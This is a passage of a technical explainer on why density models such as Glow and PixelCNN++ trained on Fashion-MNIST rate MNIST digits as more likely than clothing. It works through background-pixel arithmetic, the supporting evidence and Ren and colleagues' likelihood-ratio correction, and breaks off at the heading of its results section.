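# How background pixels in MNIST-like images distort outlier detection with density models

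## How are density models used to find outliers, and what went wrong on MNIST?

A density model assigns a probability, or a probability density, to every possible input of a given kind. For example, a neural network trained on photographs of clothing can take any image of the same size and return its likelihood, a single number that should be high for images that resemble the training photographs and low for all others. Density models can be used to find outliers, which are inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Machine-learning researchers call these inputs out-of-distribution (OOD) and inputs from the training source in-distribution.

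In 2018 several research groups found that density models can assign a higher likelihood to outliers than to the kind of data they were trained on. In the best-known grayscale case, models trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing, assign a higher likelihood to MNIST's small images of handwritten digits than to clothing.

### Flagging inputs by their likelihood

Outlier detection is meant to solve a problem with classifiers. A network trained to sort clothing into ten types will assign one of those types to any image, even a handwritten 7, and may do so with high confidence. Christopher Bishop described this danger in 1994 in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Industry was reluctant to rely on neural networks because it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and Bishop identified inputs that differ significantly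 from the training data as an important source of errors. He proposed a quantitative measure of an input's novelty and tested it on a network for monitoring oil pipelines.

In the modern version of this idea, an engineer trains a density model $p(x)$ on the same images as the classifier, chooses a threshold, and refuses to classify any image whose likelihood falls below it. For a clothing classifier, the engineer might set the threshold so that only 5% of new clothing images fall below it, and accept those as false alarms.

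There was a decent reason to expect this to work. The probabilities that a model assigns to all possible inputs must add up to one. A grayscale image of 784 pixels with 256 possible values each can take $256^{784}$ forms, a number with almost 1,900 digits, so the average probability per image is tiny. When training raises the likelihood of the training images, it must lower the total probability of the other images. The natural guess is that the images that lose probability are those that look nothing like the training images.

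The training procedure itself does not contain that guess, though. As Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, set it out, the aim is to bring the model $p_\theta$ close to the unknown true distribution $p^*$ of the training data, with closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*}[\log p_\theta(x)] - H(p^*).$$

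The second term, the entropy of the true distribution, does not depend on the model. Minimizing the divergence therefore means maximizing the average log-likelihood of the training images, and the calculation uses no other images.

### Log-likelihood, bits per dimension and AUROC

The likelihood of a whole image is a very small number, so researchers work with its logarithm. Suppose an image has four pixels, and a model gives their actual values the probabilities 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The image's likelihood is the product, 1/64, and its log-likelihood in base 2 is −6. The negative log-likelihood, 6 bits, is the length of the code that an ideal compressor using the model's probabilities would give the image, so more likely images have shorter codes.

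Bits per dimension are the same quantity divided by the number of pixel values, here 6/4 = 1.5. A lower score means a more likely image. A second toy image whose pixels have probabilities 1/4, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 has a likelihood of 1/1024, needs 10 bits and scores 2.5 bits per dimension. The two images differ by one bit per dimension, and the first is $2^4$ = 16 times as likely as the second. For images with 784 pixels, the same difference would mean a factor of $2^{784}$, so a small difference in bits per dimension can correspond to an enormous likelihood ratio.

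As a reference point, a model that has learned nothing and gives each of the 256 possible pixel values the probability 1/256 scores 8 bits per dimension.

Some density models work with continuous values, so they output a density, which can exceed one and gives a probability only when summed over a region. To address this, Nalisnick and colleagues followed the usual practice of adding a little random noise to the pixels during training, which pushes the model's output towards something like the probability of the original whole-number value. They called the result a "log-likelihood", as most of the literature does.

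To judge a detector without choosing a single threshold, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen outlier gets a more outlying score than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. Suppose a model needs 2,200, 2,300 and 2,400 bits to encode three garments, and 2,250 and 2,600 bits to encode two outliers. The first outlier needs more bits than one garment and the second needs more than all three, so four of the six garment–outlier pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5. If the outliers had needed 1,400 and 1,500 bits, every pair would have been ranked incorrectly and the AUROC would be 0.

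An AUROC near zero means that the score separates the two groups but ranks them in reverse. Flagging the *most* likely images instead would work only if one knew in advance which kind of outlier would turn up, because the flipped rule would miss all the outliers that the ordinary rule catches.

### Three kinds of density model

An autoregressive model handles an image one pixel at a time, usually row by row from the top left. For each pixel it produces a probability for every possible value, given the pixels that came before, and the likelihood of the image is the product of the probabilities of the values that actually occur. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

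$$\log p(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \log p(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1}).$$

The toy calculation above was of this kind. Work on this problem often uses two autoregressive models, PixelCNN and its successor PixelCNN++. Both compute exact likelihoods, and an image's log-likelihood is a sum over its pixels, so one can look up how much each pixel contributed.

A normalizing flow uses an invertible function $f$ to turn an image into a point $z = f(x)$ of the same dimension. Training shapes the function so that the images land where a simple distribution, generally a Gaussian, has its mass. The log-likelihood then has two parts:

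$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|.$$

The first part is the density at the point that $f$ maps the image to. The second corrects for stretching. If $f$ doubles distances in one direction near an image and leaves the other directions unchanged, the correction adds $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit to the log-likelihood. Flows also give exact log-likelihoods. Glow (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) is a flow for images.

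A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder network that compresses the image to a short code and a decoder network that turns the code into a prediction for every pixel. Computing the exact likelihood would require adding up the contributions of all possible codes, which is infeasible in practice. Training therefore maximizes a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and the reported scores are approximations.

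### Digits and clothes

LeCun and colleagues introduced MNIST in 1998. It contains 70,000 images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values between 0 (black) and 255 (white). The digits are light strokes on a black background.

By 2017 classifiers had passed 99.7% accuracy on MNIST. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) introduced a harder replacement, *Fashion-MNIST*, built from the catalogue of the online retailer Zalando. They copied MNIST's format, including the file type and the split between training and test images, so that researchers could switch datasets by changing one download address. The ten classes are T-shirts, trousers, pullovers, dresses, coats, sandals, shirts, sneakers, bags and ankle boots.

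The way they made the images determines how much empty space surrounds the object. They took small front-view product photographs with a light gray background, leaving out white products because these would have had too little contrast with it. They trimmed edges close to the background color, shrank the longer side to 28 pixels, and padded the shorter side to 28 with the garment in the center. They then negated the intensities, which made the pale background dark and dark fabrics bright. Because of the trimming and resizing, a garment spans the frame along its longer side, and much of the empty space lies beside it.

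MNIST and Fashion-MNIST suit an outlier test because a model trained on one dataset can score the other without any conversion, and people can easily tell digits from clothing.

Most pixels in MNIST images are blank. *Spatially-sparse convolutional neural networks* (2014) reports an average of 150 non-zero pixels per digit, so on average 634 of the 784 pixels, or 81%, are exactly zero. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) classified each pixel as ink or blank and found a similar average background share of 81.3%, ranging from 75% to 90% depending on the digit.

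Roughly half of the pixels in Fashion-MNIST are zeros, but this figure is approximate and much less well documented than the one for MNIST. Published comparisons tend to be qualitative. *Bayesian Autoencoders* (2021) contrasts the high proportion of zeros in MNIST with the low proportion in Fashion-MNIST but gives no figures. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) reports that MNIST has significantly more pixels that change in few or none of the training images. If half is about right, an average digit has about 240 more black pixels than an average garment.

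### The reversal

Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether the deep generative models of 2018 could do what Bishop had proposed. They trained a Glow model small enough for a single graphics processor on Fashion-MNIST, then measured the likelihood of images it had not been trained on. They expected digits to have lower likelihoods than clothes. The table gives their averages in bits per dimension, with the conversion to bits per image.

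| Images scored by the clothing model | Bits per dimension | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, training images | 2.902 | 2,275 |
| Fashion-MNIST, test images | 2.958 | 2,319 |
| MNIST, test images | 1.833 | 1,437 |
| Random noise | 8.686 | 6,810 |

The digits came out *more* likely than the clothes by 1.125 bits per dimension, or 882 bits per image of 784 pixels. The model therefore gives a typical digit about $2^{882}$ times the likelihood of a typical garment.

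Overfitting, where a model memorizes its training images and scores everything else badly, does not explain this result. The first two rows show that new clothing images needed 0.056 bits per dimension more than the training images. Digits needed fewer bits than clothes, and that gap is twenty times as large. The gap is also not due to a few extreme scores distorting the average. Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the scores of all the images, and the digits as a whole had higher likelihoods than the clothes.

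The model had learned something, since it scores about 3 bits per dimension on clothing images, far below the 8 bits from guessing pixel values uniformly at random. Random noise scores above 8 bits, so a likelihood threshold on this model would easily catch it.

Nalisnick and colleagues also trained a Glow model on MNIST, and it scored new digits at 1.262 bits per dimension. The clothing model scored the same digits at 1.833, which is about 448 bits more per image. The clothing model is therefore a much worse model of digits than one trained on digits, yet it still gives them a better score than it gives the clothes it was trained on.

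Nalisnick and colleagues repeated the test with a PixelCNN and a VAE to check whether the problem was specific to flows such as Glow. The likelihoods of the digits shifted upwards in both. The three designs compute likelihood in quite different ways, so a quirk of one architecture is unlikely to be the cause. The same paper also reported the reversal for color images, most famously with a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on SVHN house numbers.

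At about the same time, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) observed in *WAIC, but Why?* that likelihood models trained on Fashion-MNIST assign higher densities to MNIST. Nalisnick and colleagues cite an earlier version of that paper and credit it with independently finding the color-image case. Choi and colleagues' VAE, trained on clothing, had an AUROC of 0.423 on digits, slightly below chance. The same VAE separated random noise from clothing perfectly and reached 0.920 on notMNIST, a set of printed letters, but only 0.568 on Omniglot, which contains handwritten characters from many alphabets.

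PixelCNN++ did far worse in later tests. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained ten such models on Fashion-MNIST from different random starting points and got an average AUROC of 0.089 on MNIST. This means a random digit looked more outlying than a random garment in about 9 pairs out of 100. The result varied little between runs, with a standard error of 0.002. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) found the same failure in PixelCNN++. The error has gone in the same direction across research groups and model types, but its size ranges from a slight bias in one VAE to an almost complete inversion in PixelCNN++.

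The problem occurs when models are trained on clothing and tested on digits, and it disappears when the datasets are swapped. The Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on MNIST gave Fashion-MNIST images lower likelihoods than digits, as Bishop's scheme requires. Choi and colleagues got an AUROC of 1.00, to two decimal places, when they trained their VAE on digits and tested it on clothing. These tests alone would suggest that likelihood is an excellent outlier detector.

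Proposed causes include differences in the variance of pixel values (Nalisnick and colleagues) and the blank background (Ren and colleagues). The cause must be something that digits have more of than clothes, because a model that was generally unable to tell the two datasets apart would have failed whichever dataset it was trained on.

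## Why does a blank background make an image score as more likely?

In the sum of log-probabilities that an autoregressive model computes, a blank pixel has the same weight as a pixel that shows part of the object. Ren and colleagues built their explanation of the reversal on this fact. They divide an image into background pixels $B$ and semantic pixels $S$, the ones that show the object, and split the log-likelihood accordingly:

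$$\log p(x) = \sum_{d \in B} \log p(x_d \mid x_{<d}) + \sum_{d \in S} \log p(x_d \mid x_{<d}),$$

where $x_{<d}$ stands for all the pixels before pixel $d$.

In an invented example, a model scores two images of 100 pixels each. The first has 90 blank pixels that add 0.1 bit each to its negative log-likelihood and 10 object pixels that add 12 bits each, for a total of 129 bits. The second has 50 blank pixels at 0.1 bit each and 50 object pixels at 4 bits each, for a total of 205 bits. The model predicts each object pixel far better in the second image, yet it gives the first image $2^{76}$ times the likelihood.

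The log-probability of a pixel value can never exceed zero, so no pixel can raise an image's score. A blank pixel lowers the score by almost nothing, while an object pixel in the same place would have lowered it by several bits. Since all the images in one of these tests have the same number of pixels, each extra blank pixel means one fewer object pixel and therefore a higher score.

This explains the reversal only if a model trained only on images of clothes gives blank pixels a probability close to 1, even in images of digits.

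### Predicting a black pixel from black neighbors

The first few rows that PixelCNN++ processes in a typical MNIST image are entirely black, and after a run of black pixels another black pixel is very likely. The same is true in the empty space beside a pair of trousers in Fashion-MNIST. If about half of the pixels in Fashion-MNIST are black, its 60,000 training images contain about 23 million black pixels, many of them surrounded by others, so a model trained on them has many examples from which to learn this pattern.

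This practice carries over to digits because an empty patch is identical in both datasets. If a network received only the few pixels above and to the left of the pixel it was predicting, it would assign the same probabilities in an empty patch beside a trouser leg as in one beside a 7.

Real networks use more distant pixels than that, but those pixels contribute surprisingly little. *PixelCNN++* (Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) reports 2.92 bits per dimension for a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. It also reports results for versions trained to predict each pixel from only a small window of earlier pixels. The best version with a 15-by-8 window scored 3.03, and one with an 11-by-5 window scored 3.07. Uniform guessing would score 8, so the 15-by-8 version achieved 4.97 bits of the full model's 5.08-bit improvement, even though the images it generated lacked any global structure.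 A model can therefore get nearly all of its likelihood from local regularities, which quite different kinds of image often share.

In *Shaken, and Stirred*, Umapathi and colleagues tested the dependence on neighbors using CIFAR-10 test images. They replaced the 3-by-3 neighborhood around each pixel in turn with random values and measured how far the log-likelihood fell. It fell most for PixelCNN++, less for Glow and least for a VAE. Their tests removing layers from PixelCNN++ also suggest that it predicts pixels from nearby ones.

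Flows such as Glow do not predict pixels one at a time, but a similar effect can arise through the stretching term in their likelihood. Where the surrounding pixels almost determine a pixel's value, the training data occupy a very narrow range. The flow learns to stretch that range to fill the Gaussian, which raises the log-likelihood. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) reaches a related conclusion, that flows tend to learn transformations that raise the likelihood of all structured images at once. However, a flow does not directly give a single background pixel's contribution to the log-likelihood, so the per-pixel explanation fits autoregressive models best.

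### How PixelCNN++ scores a pixel

The original PixelCNN outputs a separate probability for each of the 256 values. PixelCNN++ instead outputs the parameters of a smooth bell-shaped curve, the logistic distribution, with a center $\mu$ and a scale $s$ that sets its width. Salimans and colleagues treat the pixel as a continuous intensity that has been rounded to the nearest whole number. The probability of a value $x$ is then the area under the curve between $x - 0.5$ and $x + 0.5$:

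$$P(x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{x + 0.5 - \mu}{s}\right) - \sigma\!\left(\frac{x - 0.5 - \mu}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

PixelCNN++ generally mixes several such curves, but Ren and colleagues used only one in their Fashion-MNIST model, so the formula applies to it unchanged.

The two ends of the range need a special rule, because the curve extends below 0 and above 255 and no pixel can. Salimans and colleagues give the whole lower tail to the value 0 and the whole upper tail to the value 255. For a black pixel the second term disappears:

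$$P(0) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{0.5 - \mu}{s}\right).$$

Suppose the scale is 1, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.8 gray levels. If the pixel is mid-gray and the curve is centered exactly on its value, the probability is $\sigma(0.5) - \sigma(-0.5) = 0.245$, which gives a negative log-likelihood of 2.03 bits. If the pixel is black and the curve is centered at 0, the probability is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.622$, which gives 0.68 bits. The formula also allows the center to lie outside the range of real pixel values. With the center at −5, the probability of a black pixel is $\sigma(5.5) = 0.996$, which gives only 0.006 bits.

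The gap grows when the curve is wider. The table compares a scale of 1 with a scale of 20, which is a standard deviation of about 36 gray levels.

| Actual pixel value | Center of the curve | Cost at scale 1 (bits) | Cost at scale 20 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 2.03 | 6.32 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 0 | −5 | 0.006 | 0.82 |
| 0 | −100 | below 0.001 | 0.009 |

To give a mid-gray pixel a high probability, the model has to narrow the curve, and a pixel far from the center then takes an enormous number of bits. The model can avoid this trade-off for a black pixel by using a wide curve centered well below zero. With the center at −100 and a scale of 20, a zero takes 0.009 bits, and if a bright stroke with the value 200 begins there instead, that pixel takes about 26 bits. With the center at −5 and a scale of 1, the zero takes about as few bits, but the same stroke pixel would take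 nearly 300. Training penalizes high bit counts for both background and stroke pixels, so it should favor the wide curve, at least near places where an object might begin.

Salimans and colleagues considered the extra probability at the ends an advantage, because 255 is much more common in CIFAR-10 than the values just below it. They write that their method naturally gives 0 and 255 more probability than the neighboring values. This is true when the center of the curve lies near or beyond the end of the range, but for a curve of scale 1 centered on 5, a pixel value of 1 is more likely than 0.

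The reversal doesn't require PixelCNN++'s rule for the end values, although the rule does make black pixels score as more likely. Nalisnick and colleagues found the reversal in a PixelCNN that outputs 256 separate probabilities and has no such rule. This kind of model can learn to put almost all its probability on any value that is common enough in the training data, and black is very common in pictures of clothes. VAEs often use other formulas, such as the Bernoulli, which have their own bias.

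According to Umapathi and colleagues, PixelCNN++ gives a pixel a high likelihood when the predicted curve is narrow and centered close to the pixel's actual value. They measured both properties in a model trained on CIFAR-10 and found that it predicted SVHN house numbers more accurately and with narrower curves than CIFAR-10 photographs. They report similar results for models trained on clothing images and tested on digits.

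### A worked example

Ren and colleagues report that their clothing model needs 2.92 bits per dimension for Fashion-MNIST and 1.64 for MNIST. Multiplying by the 784 pixels in each image gives 2,289 bits for an average garment and 1,286 for an average digit. We cannot tell from these totals how many of the bits come from the background, but we can make a rough estimate with a simple assumption.

Suppose that half of a clothing image is black, that 81% of a digit image is black, and that every black pixel costs 0.1 bit in both. If $f$ is the black share of the image and $b$ its bits per dimension, the average cost of an object pixel is

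$$\frac{b - 0.1 f}{1 - f}.$$

For clothes this gives (2.92 − 0.05) / 0.5 = 5.7 bits per object pixel, and for digits (1.64 − 0.081) / 0.19 = 8.2 bits. The model predicts the strokes of a digit worse than it predicts fabric, and slightly worse than guessing uniformly, which would take 8 bits. The digit still gets the better score because it has only about 149 object pixels, while the garment has 392.

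The difference of 1,004 bits between the two images breaks down as follows:

- The digit has 243 more black pixels than the garment. Each one replaces an object pixel at 5.7 bits with a background pixel at 0.1, which saves 1,371 bits in all.
- Each of the digit's 149 stroke pixels costs about 2.5 bits more than a pixel of clothing, which adds back 367 bits.

If digit images had the same share of black pixels as clothing images and their strokes still averaged 8.2 bits per pixel, they would score about 4.15 bits per dimension, and the clothing model would correctly rank them as less likely than clothing images.

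These numbers are illustrative. The 0.1 bit and the split between background and object were not measured, and the 50% figure for clothing is approximate. The next table shows how the result changes with the number of bits assumed for a black pixel.

| Assumed cost of a black pixel (bits) | Clothing pixel (bits) | Stroke pixel (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.84 | 8.63 |
| 0.1 | 5.74 | 8.21 |
| 0.34 | 5.50 | 7.18 |
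| 0.5 | 5.34 | 6.50 |
| 0.86 | 4.98 | 4.97 |
| 1 | 4.84 | 4.37 |

The strokes are harder to predict as long as a black pixel takes less than about 0.86 bits to encode. This condition is fairly easy to meet, since 0.86 bits would mean that the model gives an average black pixel a probability of only 55%. Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model of clothing averaged 0.34 bits per pixel on an entirely black image. That figure is only a rough guide, because Glow is a different type of model and black pixels next to an object should take more bits than those in an empty image.

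Black pixels might also take more bits to encode in digit images than in clothing images, for instance because most garments have nothing like the black areas inside a 0 or an 8. If black pixels in clothing images stay at 0.1 bit each, those in digit images could take up to 0.68 bits each before strokes stopped being harder to encode than clothing pixels. At 0.1 bit per black pixel, the black share of clothing images could be as high as 65%, and clothing pixels would still take fewer bits than strokes.

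The probability the model gives to black may explain why strokes take so many bits to encode. If a black pixel takes 0.1 bit, the model gives black a probability of 93%, which leaves 7% for the other 255 values. If that 7% is spread evenly, a pixel with any one of those values takes about 12 bits. A stroke is only a few pixels wide, so much of it is edge, where black changes to another value. A coat has edges too, but it also has a large interior in which each pixel resembles the ones before it.

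People often say that the background dominates the likelihood. In the example, it does so by determining how many pixels take many bits, and that number matters more to the total than how badly the model predicts each one. The background itself accounts for only 64 of the digit's 1,286 bits, or 5%, and the strokes account for nearly all the rest.

### Why the reversal runs one way

The same arithmetic explains why a model trained on digits easily detects clothes as outliers. When a clothing model scores a digit, the unfamiliar strokes lower the likelihood, but they cover few pixels, which raises it by more. When a digit model scores clothes, the fabric is unfamiliar and covers many pixels, and both lower the likelihood.

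Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow models give a sense of how large the margin is. Their model trained on digits scores new digits at 1.262 bits per dimension. Suppose half the pixels in an average garment image are black and take 0.1 bit each. To give that image the same score, the digit model would have to predict the clothing pixels at about 2.4 bits each. The Glow model trained on clothes scores new clothes at 2.958 bits per dimension, which on the same assumptions works out to 5.8 bits per clothing pixel. The digit model would therefore have to use less than half as many bits per clothing pixel as a model trained on 60,000 garment images.

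The figures are again only averages, and dividing a flow's score between pixels is cruder than it is for PixelCNN++. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the details. If a black pixel contributed zero bits, the 2.4 bits would become 2.5.

If this account is right, the reversal should also appear with other pairs of datasets when the outliers have clearly more predictable backgrounds than the training images and the unfamiliarity of the objects does not outweigh this. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, scored several datasets with a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, after resizing all images to 32 by 32 pixels and copying gray images into three color channels. Omniglot's thin handwritten characters got 0.43 bits per dimension, MNIST 0.55, Fashion-MNIST 0.83, and CIFAR-10's own test images 2.21.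 The model was trained on neither digits nor clothes and still gave digits the higher likelihood, so the advantage of digits over clothes does not depend on training on clothes.

### Ren and colleagues' evidence

Ren and colleagues support their explanation with three observations on a PixelCNN++ trained on Fashion-MNIST.

The proportion of zero-valued (black) pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with the image's log-likelihood. Squaring this gives 0.72, so a linear relationship with the proportion of black pixels would account for about 72% of the variation in log-likelihood.

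The images with the highest likelihoods were mostly sandals in Fashion-MNIST and mostly 1s in MNIST. Both have a large proportion of black pixels, because sandals have gaps between their straps and a 1 is a single stroke.

Finally, they drew heat maps of the log-likelihood of every pixel in 16 random test images from each dataset. In both datasets, the areas of high log-likelihood coincide with the background. They conclude that the background pixels cause the high likelihoods of the MNIST images. Heat maps for CIFAR-10 show the same pattern in some photographs with plain backgrounds.

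*Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (Chauhan et al., 2021) reports a similar pattern in a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST. The garment images with the highest likelihoods had many black pixels, and those with the lowest had many intermediate gray pixels.

The correlation is the weakest part of this evidence. Digits have more zero-valued pixels than clothes and also have higher likelihoods, so if the correlation is calculated over both datasets together, it partly restates what needs explaining. Any other property that separates the two datasets would also correlate with likelihood. The sandals and 1s help because they show that the relationship also holds within each dataset.

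A more serious problem is that a correlation with the number of zeros cannot show which property raises the likelihood, because images with a lot of black differ from other images in several ways at once. They have fewer edges, less texture and less variety of gray values, and they are easier to compress. For example, a 1 has more black around it than an 8, but it is also a simpler shape. Sandals may be evidence that the background itself matters, since a sandal with straps is hardly simpler than a T-shirt.

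The heat maps are better evidence because they show where in the image the model assigns high likelihood. The values in the map add up to the image's log-likelihood, so an image that is mostly high-likelihood background must score well. The maps don't show why those background pixels get high likelihood. It could be because they are black, because they belong to a uniform area of any color, or because black areas were common in training.

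### Images with nothing in them

An image that is all background is the extreme case. Dalal, Li and Taori (2019), in *Autoregressive Models*, trained a PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and tested it on all-black and all-white images. The black image scored 0.008 bits per dimension and the white one 0.16, compared with 2.92 for CIFAR-10 test images.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, three for each of its 32 by 32 pixels. The total negative log-likelihood is therefore about 25 bits for the black image, about 490 for the white one, and about 9,000 for an average photograph. On average, the model gives each value in the black image a probability of 99.4%. Dalal and colleagues used the model as an outlier detector that rejects only images with unusually low likelihood, and it accepted every black and every white image as belonging to CIFAR-10.

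They also tested generated images that looked just like real CIFAR-10 photographs to a human viewer. These scored 6.52 bits per dimension, more than twice the score of the real photographs, which means their likelihood was much lower. A black square, by contrast, can get a much higher likelihood than any photograph, so what an image depicts has little to do with either result.

Other models behave similarly. The entirely black image scored 0.339 bits per dimension under Nalisnick and colleagues' clothing model, or 266 bits in total, compared with 1,437 for an average digit and 2,319 for an average garment. Adding a digit to the black image makes it less likely, as it should, but the digit is too small to cancel the advantage of the surrounding black. *Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2021) reports that single-color images also get the highest likelihoods under a later type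 of flow trained on CIFAR-10.

The heat maps leave open whether a background has to be black to score as likely. Nalisnick and colleagues' CIFAR-10 Glow model gave a uniform image of the value 128 a score of 0.589 bits per dimension, compared with 3.464 for photographs (lower means more likely). Because 128 is in the middle of the range, this result suggests that a uniform area can score as likely without being black or white.

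A single color isn't always enough to make an image score as likely, though. Umapathi and colleagues tested single-color images on a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the log-likelihood ranged from close to 0 down to about −20,000, depending on the color. Divided over 3,072 values, the lower figure is at least 6.5 bits per value, which is far worse than a photograph's score. Serrà and colleagues had earlier found much better scores with the same type of model. Their random single-color images averaged 0.25 bits per value and had a higher likelihood than training images in more than 99% of comparisons.

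The two findings are hard to reconcile and may reflect differences in architecture or training. The range may be wide because a uniform area gets a high likelihood only if the network has learned to continue that particular color. If the network centers a narrow distribution a few levels away from the actual value, the same error lowers the likelihood at every pixel. This is very unlikely for a model trained on Fashion-MNIST and a black background, because the dataset contains so much black. Chauhan and colleagues found a milder effect in VAEs, where uniform black and white images score better than uniform gray ones, even when the output gives each pixel value its own probability.

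### Changing the image or the model

The most direct test of this explanation would change a digit's background without changing the digit, for example by cropping the empty margins from an MNIST image or filling them with something less predictable. One could then check whether the model trained on clothing still assigns the digit a higher likelihood than images of clothes. Published experiments seem to come close to this test but not to run it exactly. It is also difficult in practice, because cropping a digit and enlarging it to 28 by 28 pixels thickens the strokes, and replacing the black with an even gray creates a background absent from the model's training data.

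Dalal and colleagues came close to such a test by accident. They tried to raise the likelihood of some images under a PixelCNN++ for digits by adjusting the pixels step by step along the model's gradient. The attempt failed, and the images filled with noise. Real MNIST digits went from 0.6 to 7 bits per dimension after a few steps, although they looked the same as before.

The edge rule suggests how an invisible change could add so many bits. With the center of the curve at −5 and a scale of 1, a pixel with the value 0 takes 0.006 bits to encode, while a pixel with the value 1, which looks the same, takes 8.6. If the background makes up four-fifths of the pixels, raising them by one gray level could multiply the total for the whole image. The experiment shows that noise can remove a digit's high likelihood while leaving the digit intact, but it doesn't show how much of the increase in bits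 came from the background, because the noise was not limited to it.

Serrà and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on images without any object. They averaged random noise over square blocks and enlarged the result to the original size, so that each block became a uniform patch. The blocks measured 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels across, and at 32 the whole image was one color. The log-likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose with each increase in block size, and PixelCNN++ gave similar results.

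This is good evidence that uniform areas cause high likelihoods, because Serrà and colleagues controlled how large the areas were. It also fits the explanation that pixels are predictable from their neighbors, since more pixels repeat the previous one in an image made of larger blocks. But these images have no black surround or foreground object, so the effect does not require a background in the ordinary sense. This limits what one can conclude from the correlation with zeros.

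An experiment in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* changed the model rather than the images. A flow contains small networks that use some of the pixels to compute how to shift and scale the others. The paper describes adding a narrow bottleneck to these networks to force the flow to learn global structure instead of correlations between nearby pixels. As the bottleneck narrowed, a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST assigned lower likelihoods to outliers, while the likelihood of clothing images stayed the same.

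Restricting local prediction removed the outliers' likelihood advantage selectively. That should not have happened if the advantage came from some property of the images that any good model must assign high likelihood to, so the result supports the claim that easy local prediction raises the likelihood of outliers. The bottleneck affects predictions everywhere in the image, including inside the strokes, so the result does not show that background pixels in particular are responsible.

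## How does subtracting a background model's score correct the result?

If blank pixels give digits their high likelihood, one remedy is to also score each image with a second model that predicts blank areas about as well as the main model but has learned much less about clothes. Subtracting the second model's log-likelihood from the main model's should leave the part that depends on the object. Ren and colleagues proposed this correction, called the likelihood ratio, together with their explanation of the reversal.

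### Deriving the ratio

Write $x_B$ for an image's background pixels and $x_S$ for its semantic pixels. Ren and colleagues assume that the two groups arise independently, so the likelihood factors:

$$p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S).$$

An outlier detector would ideally use only $p(x_S)$. But images don't come with labels that sort their pixels into the two groups, and it can be unclear where to draw the line, for example at a black stripe across a sweater. Ren and colleagues therefore train a background model $p_{\theta_0}$ alongside the main model $p_\theta$ and take the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

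$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \big[\log p_\theta(x_B) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_B)\big] + \big[\log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)\big].$$

If both models predict the background equally well, the first bracket is zero and only the semantic part remains. For clothes, that part should be positive, because the main model learned from clean garments and should give their pixels a higher probability than the background model does. For digits, it should be small, because neither model has learned anything about pen strokes. A low ratio therefore marks an outlier. The main model's likelihood alone can't provide this comparison, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the same point about density models in general.

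Measured in bits, the ratio is the number of bits an image takes under the background model minus the number it takes under the main model. In the earlier example of two 100-pixel images, the image with 10 object pixels took 129 bits under the main model and the one with 50 took 205, so plain likelihood favored the first. Suppose the background model also uses 0.1 bit per blank pixel, but uses 10 bits per object pixel in the first image, where the main model used 12, and 6 in the second, where the main model used 4. Its totals are 109 and 305 bits. The ratios are −20 and +100, so the second image now scores higher.

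The independence assumption is doubtful for clothes, since the shape of the black area around a pair of trousers already shows that the object is a pair of trousers. Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN++ don't need it, though, because one can sort the per-pixel terms of their log-likelihood into two groups without assuming anything. If the background terms cancel, what remains is

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) \approx \sum_{d \in S} \log \frac{p_\theta(x_d \mid x_{<d})}{p_{\theta_0}(x_d \mid x_{<d})}.$$

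The whole method then depends on whether the background terms really do cancel.

### Training the background model

The background model needs training images in which the blank areas are still recognizable but the clothes are not. Ren and colleagues make them by adding noise, in a procedure modeled on genetic mutation (they developed the method for bacterial DNA):

1. Train the main model on the original images.
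2. Make a noisy copy of the training set. Each pixel has a probability $\mu$, the perturbation rate, of getting a new value drawn at random from the 256 possible ones.
3. Train a background model with the same architecture on the noisy copy, optionally with an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$ on its weights.
4. Score each new image, without added noise, under both models, and flag it if the difference falls below a threshold.

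At $\mu = 0.3$ this changes about 235 of the 784 pixels. Most pixels in an empty area stay black, so the background model can still learn that black usually follows black. Seams and fabric textures are harder to learn because they depend on the exact values of neighboring pixels, and nearly a third of those values are now wrong.

The L2 penalty adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. This favors small weights, which usually make predictions smoother and less closely fitted to the details of the training images. Ren and colleagues cite Bishop (1995), who showed that, under some conditions, training on noisy inputs is equivalent to adding such a penalty.

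The method doubles the running time because every image needs two scores. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists the separate background model as a drawback of likelihood-ratio methods because it adds computation and is not always easy to build.

### Results on clothes and digits

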